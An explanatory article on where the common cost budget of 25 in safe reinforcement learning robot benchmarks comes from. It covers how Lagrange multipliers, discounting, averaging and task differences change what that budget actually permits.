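# How cost budgets are chosen in safe reinforcement learning experiments on robots

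## What is a cost budget, and what does a number such as 25 permit?

In reinforcement learning, a robot acts, a reward signal scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour so that later attempts score higher. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which records unsafe behaviour, and a limit on the average total cost per attempt. This limit is the cost budget, usually written d, though some papers call it the cost limit or the cost threshold. The experimenter chooses it before training starts, and 25 is a common choice in simulation.

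*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes a task in which a small wheeled robot has to cross a floor to reach a goal. The task is part of Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. Several circular hazard zones lie between the robot and the goal. The zones are not solid, so the robot can drive straight through them, and this is often the fastest route. The robot receives reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, after which a new goal appears. It incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends inside a zone and 0 for every other step.

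An episode is one run from a starting state to a fixed time limit or an early end. In Safety Gym, the simulator shuffles the floor layout before each episode, which lasts 1,000 steps. The policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Here, it is a neural network, and training changes it.

### The constrained problem

The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process. Among all policies, the algorithm looks for the one that solves

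maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where r and c are the reward and the cost at each step, T is the last step, and E is an average over the episodes that the policy would produce, with all their random layouts and random actions. Ray and colleagues describe d as a hyperparameter that a human selects. They also merge every kind of hazard into one signal, so that a step counts as 1 whether the robot has clipped the edge of a zone, driven through its centre or knocked into a fragile vase.

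Ray and colleagues argue for a limit on cost, rather than a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward for each unsafe step, because nobody can work out the right penalty in advance. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. No formula gives the penalty that will produce a desired level of safety. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the budget d corresponds to this point. This gives d a clear meaning in principle, but the mathematics works equally well for any d, so the experimenter cannot use it to determine whether 25 steps in a painted circle is anywhere near the saturation point.

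### How training holds cost near the budget

Something has to turn d into pressure on the policy, and a widely used device is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on cost that changes during training. Ray and colleagues set up a contest over the quantity

expected return − multiplier × (expected episode cost − d)

in which the policy moves to raise the quantity and the multiplier, which may not go below zero, moves to lower it. While the multiplier stands still, the policy's half of the contest is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each unsafe step takes a fixed amount off the reward. The multiplier's half follows by gradient descent. The slope of the quantity with respect to the multiplier is −(cost − d), so a small step downhill gives

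new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (measured cost − d))

With a budget of d = 25 and a step size of 0.005, suppose the multiplier starts at 0. If the first batch of episodes averages 65 unsafe steps per episode, the multiplier rises by 0.005 × (65 − 25) to 0.2, and each unsafe step then reduces the robot's reward by 0.2. If the second batch averages 45, the multiplier rises to 0.3. If the third averages 20, it falls to 0.275.

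When cost falls below d, the penalty weakens, so cost tends to drift back up to the budget during training if cutting through the hazard zones is quicker. A budget of 25 therefore works more like a target than a ceiling. The exception is d = 0, where the measured cost can never fall below the budget, so the multiplier can never come down.

Training with a budget also controls cost only approximately. Ray and colleagues trained policies on 18 Safety Gym tasks with three random seeds each. Their baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignored cost in these runs. When they added a multiplier to PPO, its average excess over 25 at the end of training was about 2.6 percent of the baseline's, and its reward was about 24 percent of the baseline's. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which computes a new penalty at every update instead of carrying a multiplier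 over from the previous one, had 59 percent of the baseline's excess. A reported budget of 25 is therefore a training target, and the measured cost needs to be checked separately.

### Steps, rates and seconds

Ray and colleagues used d = 25 in every constrained run. Over 1,000 steps, this allows an average cost per step, or cost rate, of 25 / 1,000 = 0.025, so the robot may spend one step in forty inside a hazard zone.

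Converting the budget to seconds requires an assumption about how long a step lasts. If a step lasts 0.02 seconds, an episode takes 20 seconds and the budget allows half a second in the zones. The walking simulations in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) use steps of 0.025 seconds, and 25 steps of that length would last 0.625 seconds.

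The length of the episode matters more. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) sets a limit of 5 on a toy navigation task whose episodes last at most 50 steps. If the budget counts unsafe steps, this allows one in ten over a full episode, four times the rate that a budget of 25 allows over 1,000 steps. The budget also stays the same when an episode ends early, so a robot that falls over after 100 steps, 25 of them unsafe, has kept to a budget of 25 despite being unsafe a quarter of the time.

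### Discounted budgets

Everything so far assumes that an unsafe step counts the same whenever it happens. Many papers instead write the constraint with a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes a bound on discounted cost as the most common experimental setting. Discounting is convenient because learning algorithms already estimate discounted sums of reward, but it changes how much cost a given budget permits. At γ = 0.99, the weights of all the steps in a long episode add up to about 100, so a budget of 25 on discounted cost allows a steady cost of about 0.25 per step. That is ten times the 0.025 per step that the same budget allows when costs are simply added up over a 1,000-step episode.

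And that is only for a steady rate. Since late steps weigh so little, the timing of the unsafe steps can matter more than their number, as some arithmetic for a 1,000-step episode shows:

| Behaviour in the episode | Unsafe steps | Discounted cost at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe for the first 25 steps, then safe | 25 | 22.2 |
| Steady rate of 0.025 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Steady rate of 0.25 | 250 | 25.0 |
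| Safe for the first 500 steps, then unsafe to the end | 500 | 0.7 |
| Safe for the first 138 steps, then unsafe to the end | 862 | 25.0 |

All five rows satisfy a discounted budget of 25, but only the first two satisfy an undiscounted budget of 25. If a step lasts 0.02 seconds, the robot in the last row stays out of the zones for under three seconds and then stays in one for more than seventeen.

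Confusion between the discounted and undiscounted readings is easy to find. Milosevic and colleagues use a method that keeps no running total of cost. Instead, each violation lowers the probability that later reward still counts, and the constraint applies to this survival probability. To compare the method with ordinary ones on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, they convert the benchmark's budget into a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ). With a cost limit d of 25 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the threshold is 0.25 per step. This conversion is correct for a discounted budget, but their results judge policies by undiscounted episode cost. The reported costs must be undiscounted because an unconstrained policy on the HalfCheetah running task has a cost of 979, and a discounted sum of zeros and ones cannot exceed 100 at that discount factor. For an undiscounted budget of 25 over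 1,000 steps, the matching threshold would be 0.025.

The slip, if it is one, probably had little effect on the policies they report, because in these experiments they fixed the multiplier at 0.1 instead of adjusting it towards a threshold. The costs of their main method were also mostly far from 25, such as 1.3 on one task and 303 on another.

Their diagnostics show that it could matter a great deal whether the limit applies to discounted or undiscounted cost. For unconstrained policies trained with soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, they list discounted costs of 4.2 on PointGoal (the hazard-zone task with a simpler robot), 4.8 on a box-pushing task and 10.6 on a button-pressing task. Other unconstrained algorithms on the same three tasks had undiscounted episode costs of roughly 50 to 57, 36 to 53 and 250 to 333. The policies differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Still,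 a limit of 25 on discounted cost would not have constrained the robot in any of the three tasks, since a robot trained on reward alone already met it, while the same limit on undiscounted cost would have constrained it in all of them.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint on discounted cost but call a trained policy safe when its undiscounted episode cost stays under 25. Someone who copied both the definition and the number into new code would train against a much looser limit than the one used to judge whether policies are safe. It is safer for a reader to check which quantity the training code subtracts d from than to rely on the formula near the front of a paper.

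### What an average conceals

Suppose the budget is an undiscounted 25 over 1,000 steps. A robot that spends 25 steps in the hazard zones in every episode satisfies it. So does a robot that avoids the zones for 39 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside one, because its average is also 25 steps per episode (1,000 / 40). The two robots have the same cost rate too. If the zone stood for a place where someone was working, the difference between the two robots' behavior would matter much more than whether the average was 20 or 30.

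The multiplier does not distinguish them either. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, for the wheeled robots. If one episode in forty goes wrong at random, about 47 percent of batches contain no bad episode, and the penalty on cost goes down after each of them. The measured cost in the other batches is 33 or more, so the penalty goes back up. On average these changes cancel, and the policy stays the same.

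Randomised layouts make this kind of unevenness plausible, since a policy can do well on open floors and badly on the occasional crowded one. The formal definition in *CRAX* is stricter because it requires expected cost to stay within d from every starting state, but the accompanying test still averages cost over 128 episodes.

Other constraints address the tail of the cost distribution directly. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level, for example by requiring that no more than one episode in a hundred contains 50 or more unsafe steps. A per-step constraint limits the expected cost of the robot's action in each state separately, so safe behaviour in one state cannot offset unsafe behaviour in another.

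An average cost also doesn't show how unsafe steps are distributed within an episode. Twenty-five separate unsafe steps have the same cost as an unbroken run of 25. Eckel and colleagues proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to measure this difference. For each training episode, they divide the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. Algorithms collect episodes in batches between updates, and EMCC uses only the largest value from each batch. The researchers then split training into thirds and average the worst 10 percent of the batch values in each third. A score of 0.5 means that in the worst batches, the longest unsafe run lasted half an episode on average.

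They compared five algorithms, with three seeds each, on their own toy task and three tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In the toy task, a point moves towards the centre of a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside it. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate over training, 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC score was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which in a 50-step episode means runs of about 10 and 25 steps inside the circle. WCSAC constrains the average cost of the worst episodes instead of the overall average, but this did not prevent long unbroken violations.

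Batch size can bias such comparisons, because the largest value from several episodes tends to exceed the value from a single episode. On the toy task, CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, so the bias works against CPO and the gap between 0.20 and 0.50 is, if anything, too small. Elsewhere in the results, where an algorithm with large batches scores worse than one with single-episode batches, part of the difference may come from batch size alone. EMCC also describes only behaviour during training, not the finished policy. After training, WCSAC had an episode cost of 0.01 against a limit of 5, while CPO exceeded the limit at 8.28, so the budget and EMCC rank the two algorithms in opposite orders.

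A policy that ignores the constraint can also get a low score if it takes a short route. On the three versions of the toy task where the circle can be entered, one multiplier-based algorithm had the lowest late scores, around 0.2, because its policy went straight across the circle. Its episode cost was about 9, nearly twice the limit. Eckel and colleagues accept that the measure should be read together with total cost.

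Their PointGoal results, which used a limit of 25, come closest to the robot on the hazard floor. CPO's cost rate over training was 0.01, well under the 0.025 per step that the budget allows over 1,000 steps. Its EMCC score in the last third of training was 0.19, so the worst batches included an unbroken violation of about 190 steps in a 1,000-step episode. Eckel and colleagues then tested the finished policies for ten episodes per seed. The average cost was 42.6, over the limit, and the average for the worse half of the episodes was 85.2. Because the second figure is exactly twice the first, the better half of the episodes must have had no cost.

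## Where did the budget of 25 come from, and how did it spread?

Eckel, Milosevic, Tomilin and their colleagues all used a budget of 25. The number first appears in the 2019 experiments that introduced Safety Gym, where Ray and colleagues used it as a budget for hazard-zone tasks. They gave no reason for choosing it, and later software and papers seem to have reused it without giving one either.

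### Budgets before Safety Gym

Two years earlier, researchers were choosing a separate budget for each task. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CPO algorithm and tested it on simulated robots, which were a simple point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward by running around a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrower safe strip. In the Gather task, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up. The paper's appendix lists five budgets.

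| Task | Budget | Steps per episode | Budget per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50 to 65 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 0.007 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 0.0004 |

The last column divides each budget by the number of steps in an episode. The paper's formal constraint discounts later costs by a factor of 0.995 per step. If the budgets apply to discounted cost, the humanoid's budget of 10 would allow a steady cost of about 0.05 per step instead of 0.01. The Gather budgets are easier to interpret, at least without discounting, because a budget of 0.1 allows an average of one bomb every ten episodes.

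Achiam and colleagues give no reason for any of these numbers in the appendix, although they explain some smaller choices. For example, they searched over three values of a parameter used in estimating costs, and they tried two learning rates for the multiplier in a competing method and kept the one that worked better. The only check they describe on the budgets was whether the limits changed behaviour. They trained trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an unconstrained algorithm and an older relative of PPO, and confirmed that the behaviour with the highest reward broke the limits.

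They also built in a margin of safety on every task except Point-Gather, by constraining the cost plus a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. A budget of 10 on this sum should therefore leave the robot with fewer than 10 actual unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues left out the added estimate when they ran CPO in 2019.

### The 2019 experiments

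Achiam was also one of the three creators of Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues complained that papers on safe exploration used different tasks and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to tell which methods were better. They built Safety Gym to standardize the robots, tasks, hazards and cost signal. The simulator reports a cost at each step, but they deliberately left the budget to the human who designs the system.

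They had to make that choice for their own experiments. The number appears in a paragraph on hyperparameters, between the size of the neural networks and the size of the training batches: "In all constrained cases, we set d = 25 for the expected cost limit." The cost rate of 0.025 that they give a few lines later is derived from the budget, so it cannot be the reason they chose 25.

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms in 18 environments, which combined three robots (a point, a wheeled car and a quadruped called Doggo), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. The algorithms were PPO and TRPO without constraints, versions of both with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 270 training runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps for the point and the car and 100 million for Doggo. The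 researchers hand-tuned other settings for each class of algorithm but used the same budget for sparse and dense layouts.

The computation required is a plausible reason why "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested only one budget, though the paper does not give it. Testing the three constrained algorithms at a second budget would have meant another 162 runs, 54 of them with the Doggo robot. The paper already described the full set of 18 environments as taxing and recommended a subset of six to researchers with less computing power.

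The results do show that a budget of 25 was workable, because it separated the constrained algorithms from the unconstrained ones. The scoring depends on this separation, since dividing an algorithm's excess cost by PPO's is only informative if PPO exceeds the budget. Ray and colleagues set a minimum of one millionth for the denominator, presumably in case PPO stayed within the budget. But a budget of 15 or 35 might have separated the algorithms just as well, and the separation doesn't show whether 25 unsafe steps are few enough.

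### How the number reached running robots

The budget of 25 did not become standard straight away. The following year, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) introduced the FOCOPS algorithm in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. They cited Safety Gym and compared FOCOPS with the same multiplier-based methods, but set their own limits. For Ant-Circle and Humanoid-Circle, they kept the geometry, reward and cost function that Achiam and colleagues used in 2017 but raised the limit from 10 to 50. For six running and swimming robots, they calculated a separate limit for each from the speed of an unconstrained robot.

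*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) then combined the two lines of work in one benchmark. It rebuilt OpenAI's original benchmark, whose code had become outdated, partly because it depended on an interface to the physics simulator that lost support after 2021. It kept the point, the car and Doggo along with the goal, button and push tasks, and added others, including "velocity" tasks in which a running robot has to satisfy a speed constraint. Ji, Zhang and colleagues also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms.

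An overlapping team at Peking University built a second library, *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), to replace OpenAI's collection of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which relied on a deprecated version of the TensorFlow software. The library covers dozens of algorithms, and the team wanted it to standardise the field's tools and methods.

The published results for OmniSafe all use a cost limit of 25.00. *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of the library's documentation, reports results for 20 algorithms, four of which ignore cost, on eight navigation tasks and six velocity tasks. The developers give no reason there for the limit they used.

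In Safety Gym, the budget of 25 limited the steps that a robot spent in hazard zones, hitting objects or pressing wrong buttons, whereas in the velocity tasks it limits the steps that a robot spends above a speed threshold. It isn't obvious why the same number should suit both. The developers ran FOCOPS at 25 on six robots for which Zhang and colleagues had calculated six different limits.

A budget can spread through a library's recommended settings without anyone choosing it again, because researchers who use the library to compare a new method with older ones can copy all the settings together. Researchers commonly copy other settings this way. For example, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) took the hyperparameters for one group of baseline algorithms from OmniSafe's recommendations, with some changes to speed up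 training.

### Checking one citation

Li and colleagues tested a new algorithm on velocity tasks, navigation tasks and simulated driving. In their appendix, they set the limit for the velocity tasks to 25, "as recommended in the original paper", citing Zhang, Vuong and Ross. If the citation were right, 25 would have a source independent of Safety Gym, and perhaps a reason behind it.

The limits in the FOCOPS experiments do not support it. Li and colleagues used four robots, and the speed-task limits that Zhang and colleagues set for the same four were quite different:

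| Robot | Limit in the FOCOPS experiments | Limit in Li and colleagues' appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 82.75 | 25 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 25 |
| Ant | 103.12 | 25 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 25 |

The FOCOPS limit closest to 25 is 24.52, for a swimming robot that Li and colleagues left out. The number 25 itself appears in the FOCOPS paper as a percentage. In one appendix, Zhang and colleagues retrained their algorithm with limits at 25, 50 and 75 percent of an unconstrained robot's cost, to check that it worked at different limits.

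The two papers also measure cost differently. The FOCOPS limits are based on speed and set at half of what an unconstrained robot reached, so the cost appears to be a sum of speeds. Li and colleagues instead add 1 for each step above a speed threshold. Their limit of 25 for Ant is therefore not simply a stricter version of 103.12, and a number recommended for the first kind of cost would not carry over to the second.

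The mistake probably came from reading about the tasks and the limit together in OmniSafe. In the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues credit the velocity tasks to Zhang, Vuong and Ross, and the library's results for those tasks all use a limit of 25. A reader could easily assume that the limit also came from Zhang, Vuong and Ross's 2020 FOCOPS paper. This is a guess, but it fits the citation's description of the FOCOPS paper as "the original paper".

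It is also unclear which limit Li and colleagues used. Their main text gives the limit for the velocity tasks as 5 per 1,000 steps, but the appendix gives it as 25, both in the task descriptions and in a table of settings. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Li and colleagues do not explain the limit of 10 in their navigation tasks, but it probably comes from the budget of 25. Following earlier papers, they made each simulation step 2.5 times as long and used episodes of 400 steps, so an episode covers the same simulated time as 1,000 of the original steps. Dividing 25 by 2.5 gives 10, and 10 / 400 is 0.025, exactly the allowance per step that Ray and colleagues used. A search for budgets of 25 would miss this limit.

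The number changes again inside the training code. The off-policy algorithms in these experiments, which learn from stored past experience, estimate discounted cost. Li and colleagues therefore convert the limit for a whole episode with the formula

limit on discounted cost = episode limit × (1 − γᵀ) / (T × (1 − γ))

where T is the number of steps in an episode. This spreads the allowance evenly over the episode and then discounts it. For the velocity tasks, with T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 becomes 2.5. For the navigation tasks, with T = 400 and γ = 0.975, a limit of 10 becomes 1. So the same allowance of one unsafe step in forty can appear as 25, 10, 2.5 or 1.

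For simulated driving, they use a limit of 0.01, and here too they point to a precedent, an earlier paper's driving task.

### Is a shared default a good idea?

The published results for CPO are a fairly good argument for a common budget. Achiam and colleagues reported in 2017 that CPO approximately enforced its constraints in every environment. Ray and colleagues found in 2019 that it failed to fully satisfy them on virtually all of the Safety Gym tasks, and they noted that their ranking of CPO against multiplier-based methods contradicted the earlier one. In 2020, CPO's average cost was below the limit for all six robots in the FOCOPS speed experiments. Ray and colleagues inferred that their environments were harder than those of 2017. They may well be right, but the budgets and the padding on the cost had also changed, and a common budget would have removed one of the possible explanations.

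A default budget also makes it harder for researchers to choose a number that favors their own method, deliberately or not, because someone else fixed it years earlier. Suppose a new method tends to end up with a cost of about 28 and its main competitor with a cost of about 32. A researcher who chooses the budget after seeing these results can set it at 30, so that the new method passes and the competitor fails.

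One alternative is to fix a rule instead of a number, such as half the speed of an unconstrained robot. The limit then adapts to each robot, but it also depends on how the unconstrained robot was trained. OmniSafe's documentation compares three implementations of PPO on the same velocity tasks, where moving faster earns more reward. On the swimming task, their average rewards were 113, 38 and 274. Laboratories using different implementations could therefore get very different limits from the same rule, whereas a budget of 25 is the same for all of them.

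However, two experiments with a budget of 25 are comparable only if they also count cost in the same way. Li and colleagues ran the velocity tasks in a different simulator from Safety-Gymnasium's, and their navigation tasks had fewer, longer steps, so they adjusted the navigation limit to match. Keeping the limit at 25 would have made the constraint 2.5 times as loose per step, even though the reported budget would have been the same. Even with identical settings, a budget of 25 may restrict one robot much more than another.

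A single budget also makes the ranking of algorithms depend heavily on a number nobody has justified, which is hard to defend. Ray and colleagues proposed that any policy that breaks the constraint should rank below every policy that satisfies it, regardless of reward. In the OmniSafe results for PointGoal1, CPO had the highest reward of the 16 algorithms that take account of cost, at 20.46, but its cost was 28.84, above the limit of 25. PPOSaute had a reward of 7.06 and a cost of 20.04, so it comes first if the rule is applied to these averages. However, the reported spread in PPOSaute's cost was ±21.91, several times its distance from the limit. If the budget had been 30, CPO might have come first, although training against a different limit would have changed its behaviour somewhat.

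For some algorithms, the budget directly determines the measured cost. OmniSafe includes two "early terminated" methods, which end an episode when the robot runs out of budget. On several of the harder navigation tasks, both had a cost of exactly 25.00 with zero spread, along with the highest rewards of any method that takes account of cost. Their episodes possibly ended well before step 1,000, so the same budget may not mean the same cost per step for every algorithm, even within one table.

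Researchers can also tune their methods to the default budget. Ray and colleagues hand-tuned their algorithms in experiments that always used a limit of 25, and OmniSafe's published results use the same limit. Settings such as the multiplier's learning rate affect how closely cost follows the budget, and a rate that works well at 25 may work badly at 5. Achiam and colleagues warned that too small a rate fails to enforce the constraint and too large a rate makes the robot overcautious. A shared default prevents researchers from picking a budget that suits their method, but they can still tune the method to that budget, and results at 25 alone would not show whether it works as well at others.

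A fixed budget is probably still better for ranking algorithms than letting each paper choose its own, as long as each paper also gives the episode length, the step length and the definition of cost. It is much less suitable as a safety standard. Ray and colleagues left the threshold to whoever designs the system because it depends on what the system is for, which the simulator does not specify. A researcher who accepts the default has not chosen a threshold for that purpose either.

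## Is the same budget equally strict for every robot and task?

A budget of 25 is stricter for some robots than for others, because robots differ greatly in how much cost they incur without a constraint. One way to measure strictness is to divide the budget by the cost of an unconstrained baseline, a policy trained on reward alone. If the result is 50 percent, the robot has to halve that cost. At 100 percent or more, the budget is not binding, because the baseline already meets it.

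Ji and colleagues report PPO's cost on 26 single-robot Safety-Gymnasium tasks as a multiple of the limit of 25. PPO exceeded the limit on all 26, but by very different amounts. The table shows eight of these tasks. The digit in each name is the difficulty level, and the last column is 1 divided by the multiple.

| Task | PPO's cost as a multiple of 25 | Share of PPO's cost that 25 allows |
|---|---|---|
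| DoggoPush1 | 1.31 | 76% |
| PointGoal1 | 1.93 | 52% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 2.28 | 44% |
| PointCircle1 | 8.10 | 12% |
| CarButton1 | 16.09 | 6% |
| DoggoCircle1 | 33.14 | 3% |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 36.77 | 3% |
| Humanoid velocity | 38.42 | 3% |

On PointGoal1, PPO's cost was about 48 (1.93 × 25), so the point robot has to cut its cost by about half to meet a budget of 25. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, PPO's cost was about 919 (36.77 × 25), so the HalfCheetah has to cut its cost by 97 percent to meet the same budget.

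The gap comes mostly from how closely reward is tied to cost. For HalfCheetah, speed brings both reward and cost, so an unconstrained policy is unsafe on nearly every step. In PointGoal1, hazards cover only part of the floor, and PPO was unsafe on about one step in twenty even though it wasn't trained to avoid them.

How strict a budget is depends on the combination of robot and task. For Doggo, the four-legged robot, a budget of 25 allows 76 percent of the baseline's cost when it pushes a box and 3 percent when it runs in a circle. On the circle task, the same budget is four times as strict for Doggo as for the point robot. A higher difficulty level does not always make the budget stricter. When the car pushed a box, PPO's cost was 181 on Level 1 but 47 on Level 2, which is meant to be harder, so the budget is much looser on Level 2.

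### Strict is not the same as difficult

A robot can keep more of the baseline's reward on a task where the budget allows less of the baseline's cost, as Doggo's results show. On the circle task, a budget of 25 allows only 3 percent of PPO's cost, yet PPO with a Lagrange multiplier kept 77 percent of PPO's reward and used less than half of the budget. On the goal task, the same budget allows 44 percent of PPO's cost, but CPO, the best algorithm that stayed within the limit, kept 30 percent of the reward.

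The difference probably comes from what the robot has to learn. In the circle task, it can avoid nearly all cost by staying inside a fixed boundary, but in the goal task it has to steer around hazards whose positions change each episode. CPO also used only half of its budget on the goal task, so a larger budget might not have helped it much. The ratio measures how far cost has to fall, but not how much reward the robot loses as a result.

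The ratio of the budget to the unconstrained cost also depends on how well the baseline was trained, as does a speed limit set at half of an unconstrained robot's speed. In one group of Safety-Gymnasium tasks, separate controllers drive different parts of a robot's body. Ji and colleagues trained two unconstrained algorithms, MAPPO and HAPPO, on a humanoid divided in this way. HAPPO earned 2.8 times as much reward as MAPPO, and its cost was 2.7 times as high. A cost limit of 25 is 16 percent of MAPPO's cost, 6 percent of HAPPO's, and 3 percent of the cost of ordinary PPO, which controlled the whole body and earned far more reward than either. A poor baseline can therefore make a strict budget look lenient, perhaps because a humanoid that can barely run has few chances to exceed a speed limit.

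### Budgets that are not binding

A budget can also be too loose to constrain a robot on some tasks. Tomilin and colleagues set a budget of 25 for all eight tasks in the CRAX benchmark. In Humanoid Height, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, and its cost grows as it rises above a set height. In Walker Pathway, a two-legged robot walks along a path with hazard zones, and its cost depends on how far its feet go into them. At Level 1, unconstrained PPO ended with average costs of 20.2 on Humanoid Height and 15.0 on Walker Pathway, both within the budget, but 1,153 on Humanoid Velocity.

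A small budget per step does not prevent this. Walker Pathway episodes last up to 2,000 steps, so a budget of 25 allows 0.0125 per step. A reaching task with a robot arm has 200-step episodes, so the same budget allows 0.125 per step, yet PPO exceeded it with a cost of 84.8. Part of the explanation may be that Walker Pathway's cost grows with the square of how far a foot has gone into a zone. A foot nine-tenths of the way out from the centre incurs one hundredth of the cost of a foot at the centre, so the robot can step on the edges of many zones before its cost reaches 25.

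Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is not binding on these two tasks and that the methods differ there only in reward. The four constrained methods whose training they tracked never exceeded a cost of 25. A low cost on these tasks is therefore not evidence that a safety method works.

Ideally, a safety method should not reduce reward when it isn't needed. If cost never exceeds the budget, the multiplier should stay at zero, and PPO with a multiplier should behave like plain PPO. On Walker Pathway, it roughly did, with a reward of 8,974 against PPO's 8,262. On Humanoid Height, however, its reward was 2,793 against PPO's 5,230, although its cost was only 6.4. This is possibly because the code updates the multiplier using a limit per step, which is 0.025 for a 1,000-step episode. A humanoid that falls after 200 steps with a total cost of 10 has averaged 0.05 per step, twice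 that limit, although its total is well below the budget of 25.

Whether the budget is binding can also depend on the algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues trained unconstrained soft actor-critic on four of the Level 1 tasks, and it exceeded the budget of 25 on all of them, including Humanoid Height. So the same budget on the same task can constrain a method built on soft actor-critic but not one built on PPO.

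### A budget of 20 on every task

If one budget is too strict for some tasks and too loose for others, researchers can choose a budget for each task. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026; a different team from Li, Kooij and Spaan) tested both approaches in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. Their main experiments used budgets of 5 for three running robots, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. In an appendix, they repeated the experiments with a budget of 20 throughout.

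The experiments compared four methods. PPO with a multiplier received the true cost signal. The other three, including the paper's own method, PbCRL, had to learn what counts as unsafe from comparisons between pairs of episodes. The table gives the average returns (total reward per episode) on the two tasks where the uniform budget was stricter.

| Task and budget | PPO with true cost | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT |
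|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, 35 | 4.77 | 3.20 | 1.07 | 4.09 |
| Push, 20 | 1.81 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 1.90 |
| Button, 40 | 8.96 | 8.73 | −2.01 | 9.01 |
| Button, 20 | 2.62 | 1.78 | −2.73 | 1.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that returns fell to near zero for every method, so that the methods' capabilities became indistinguishable. Errors in learning the cost can't explain the large fall, because the method with the true cost lost 62 percent of its return on Push and 71 percent on Button. But "indistinguishable" is a little too strong, because RLSF still did clearly worse than the others on Button, and PPO-BT still exceeded the budget on both tasks, with costs of 28.2 and 25.7.

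They chose budgets by task for "informative evaluation", arguing that a loose limit makes a simple task vacuous and a tight limit makes a complex task infeasible. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first. On the three running tasks, 20 was four times as loose as the original budget, but PPO with the true cost still ended with costs between 19.5 and 20.8, so the budget was still binding and the tasks had not become vacuous. The same algorithm also met the budget of 20 on the complex tasks, with costs of 19.8 on Push and 18.5 on Button, so the budget was not strictly infeasible there, but the algorithm earned much less reward.

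Choosing budgets by difficulty did not make them equally strict either. Li and colleagues report no unconstrained baseline for these tasks, but the PPO costs from Ji and colleagues allow a rough comparison, assuming the navigation tasks are the Level 1 versions.

| Task | PPO's cost | Budget chosen for the task | Share of PPO's cost allowed | Share allowed by a budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
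| HalfCheetah velocity | 933 | 5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Goal | 48 | 20 | 41% | 41% |
| Push | 58 | 35 | 61% | 35% |
| Button | 151 | 40 | 26% | 13% |

The loosest of these tasks allows about 19 times as large a share as the strictest with a uniform budget, and about 113 times as large with the chosen budgets. The chosen budgets are stricter where a robot can become safe without losing much reward, and looser where it would lose a lot.

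That is sensible for comparing algorithms, because it is hard to rank methods when they all nearly fail. But it is a strange way to decide how much danger to tolerate. Button is the hardest of the three navigation tasks because it has moving obstacles as well as fixed ones, and it also has the largest budget. If the obstacles stood for people, the robot would be allowed to hit them more often because they were harder to avoid.

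Suppose instead that there were good reason to allow at most 20 unsafe steps per episode. The results at 20 would then matter most, and we would naturally conclude that none of these methods can yet do the Button task both safely and well. We would not conclude this from the results at a budget of 40, where three of the four methods have returns close to 9.

### Averaging across tasks

Benchmarks often combine results from many tasks into one score, which can hide differences in strictness. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues report the percentage of tasks on which each method's cost ended below the budget of 25. Unconstrained PPO counts as "safe" on two of the eight Level 1 tasks (25 percent), the two where the budget is not binding. Every method passes those two tasks, so they raise every score. Without them, PPO's score falls to zero, and the score of PPOSauté, which shows the policy how much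 of its budget remains, falls from 38 percent to 17 percent (one task in six).

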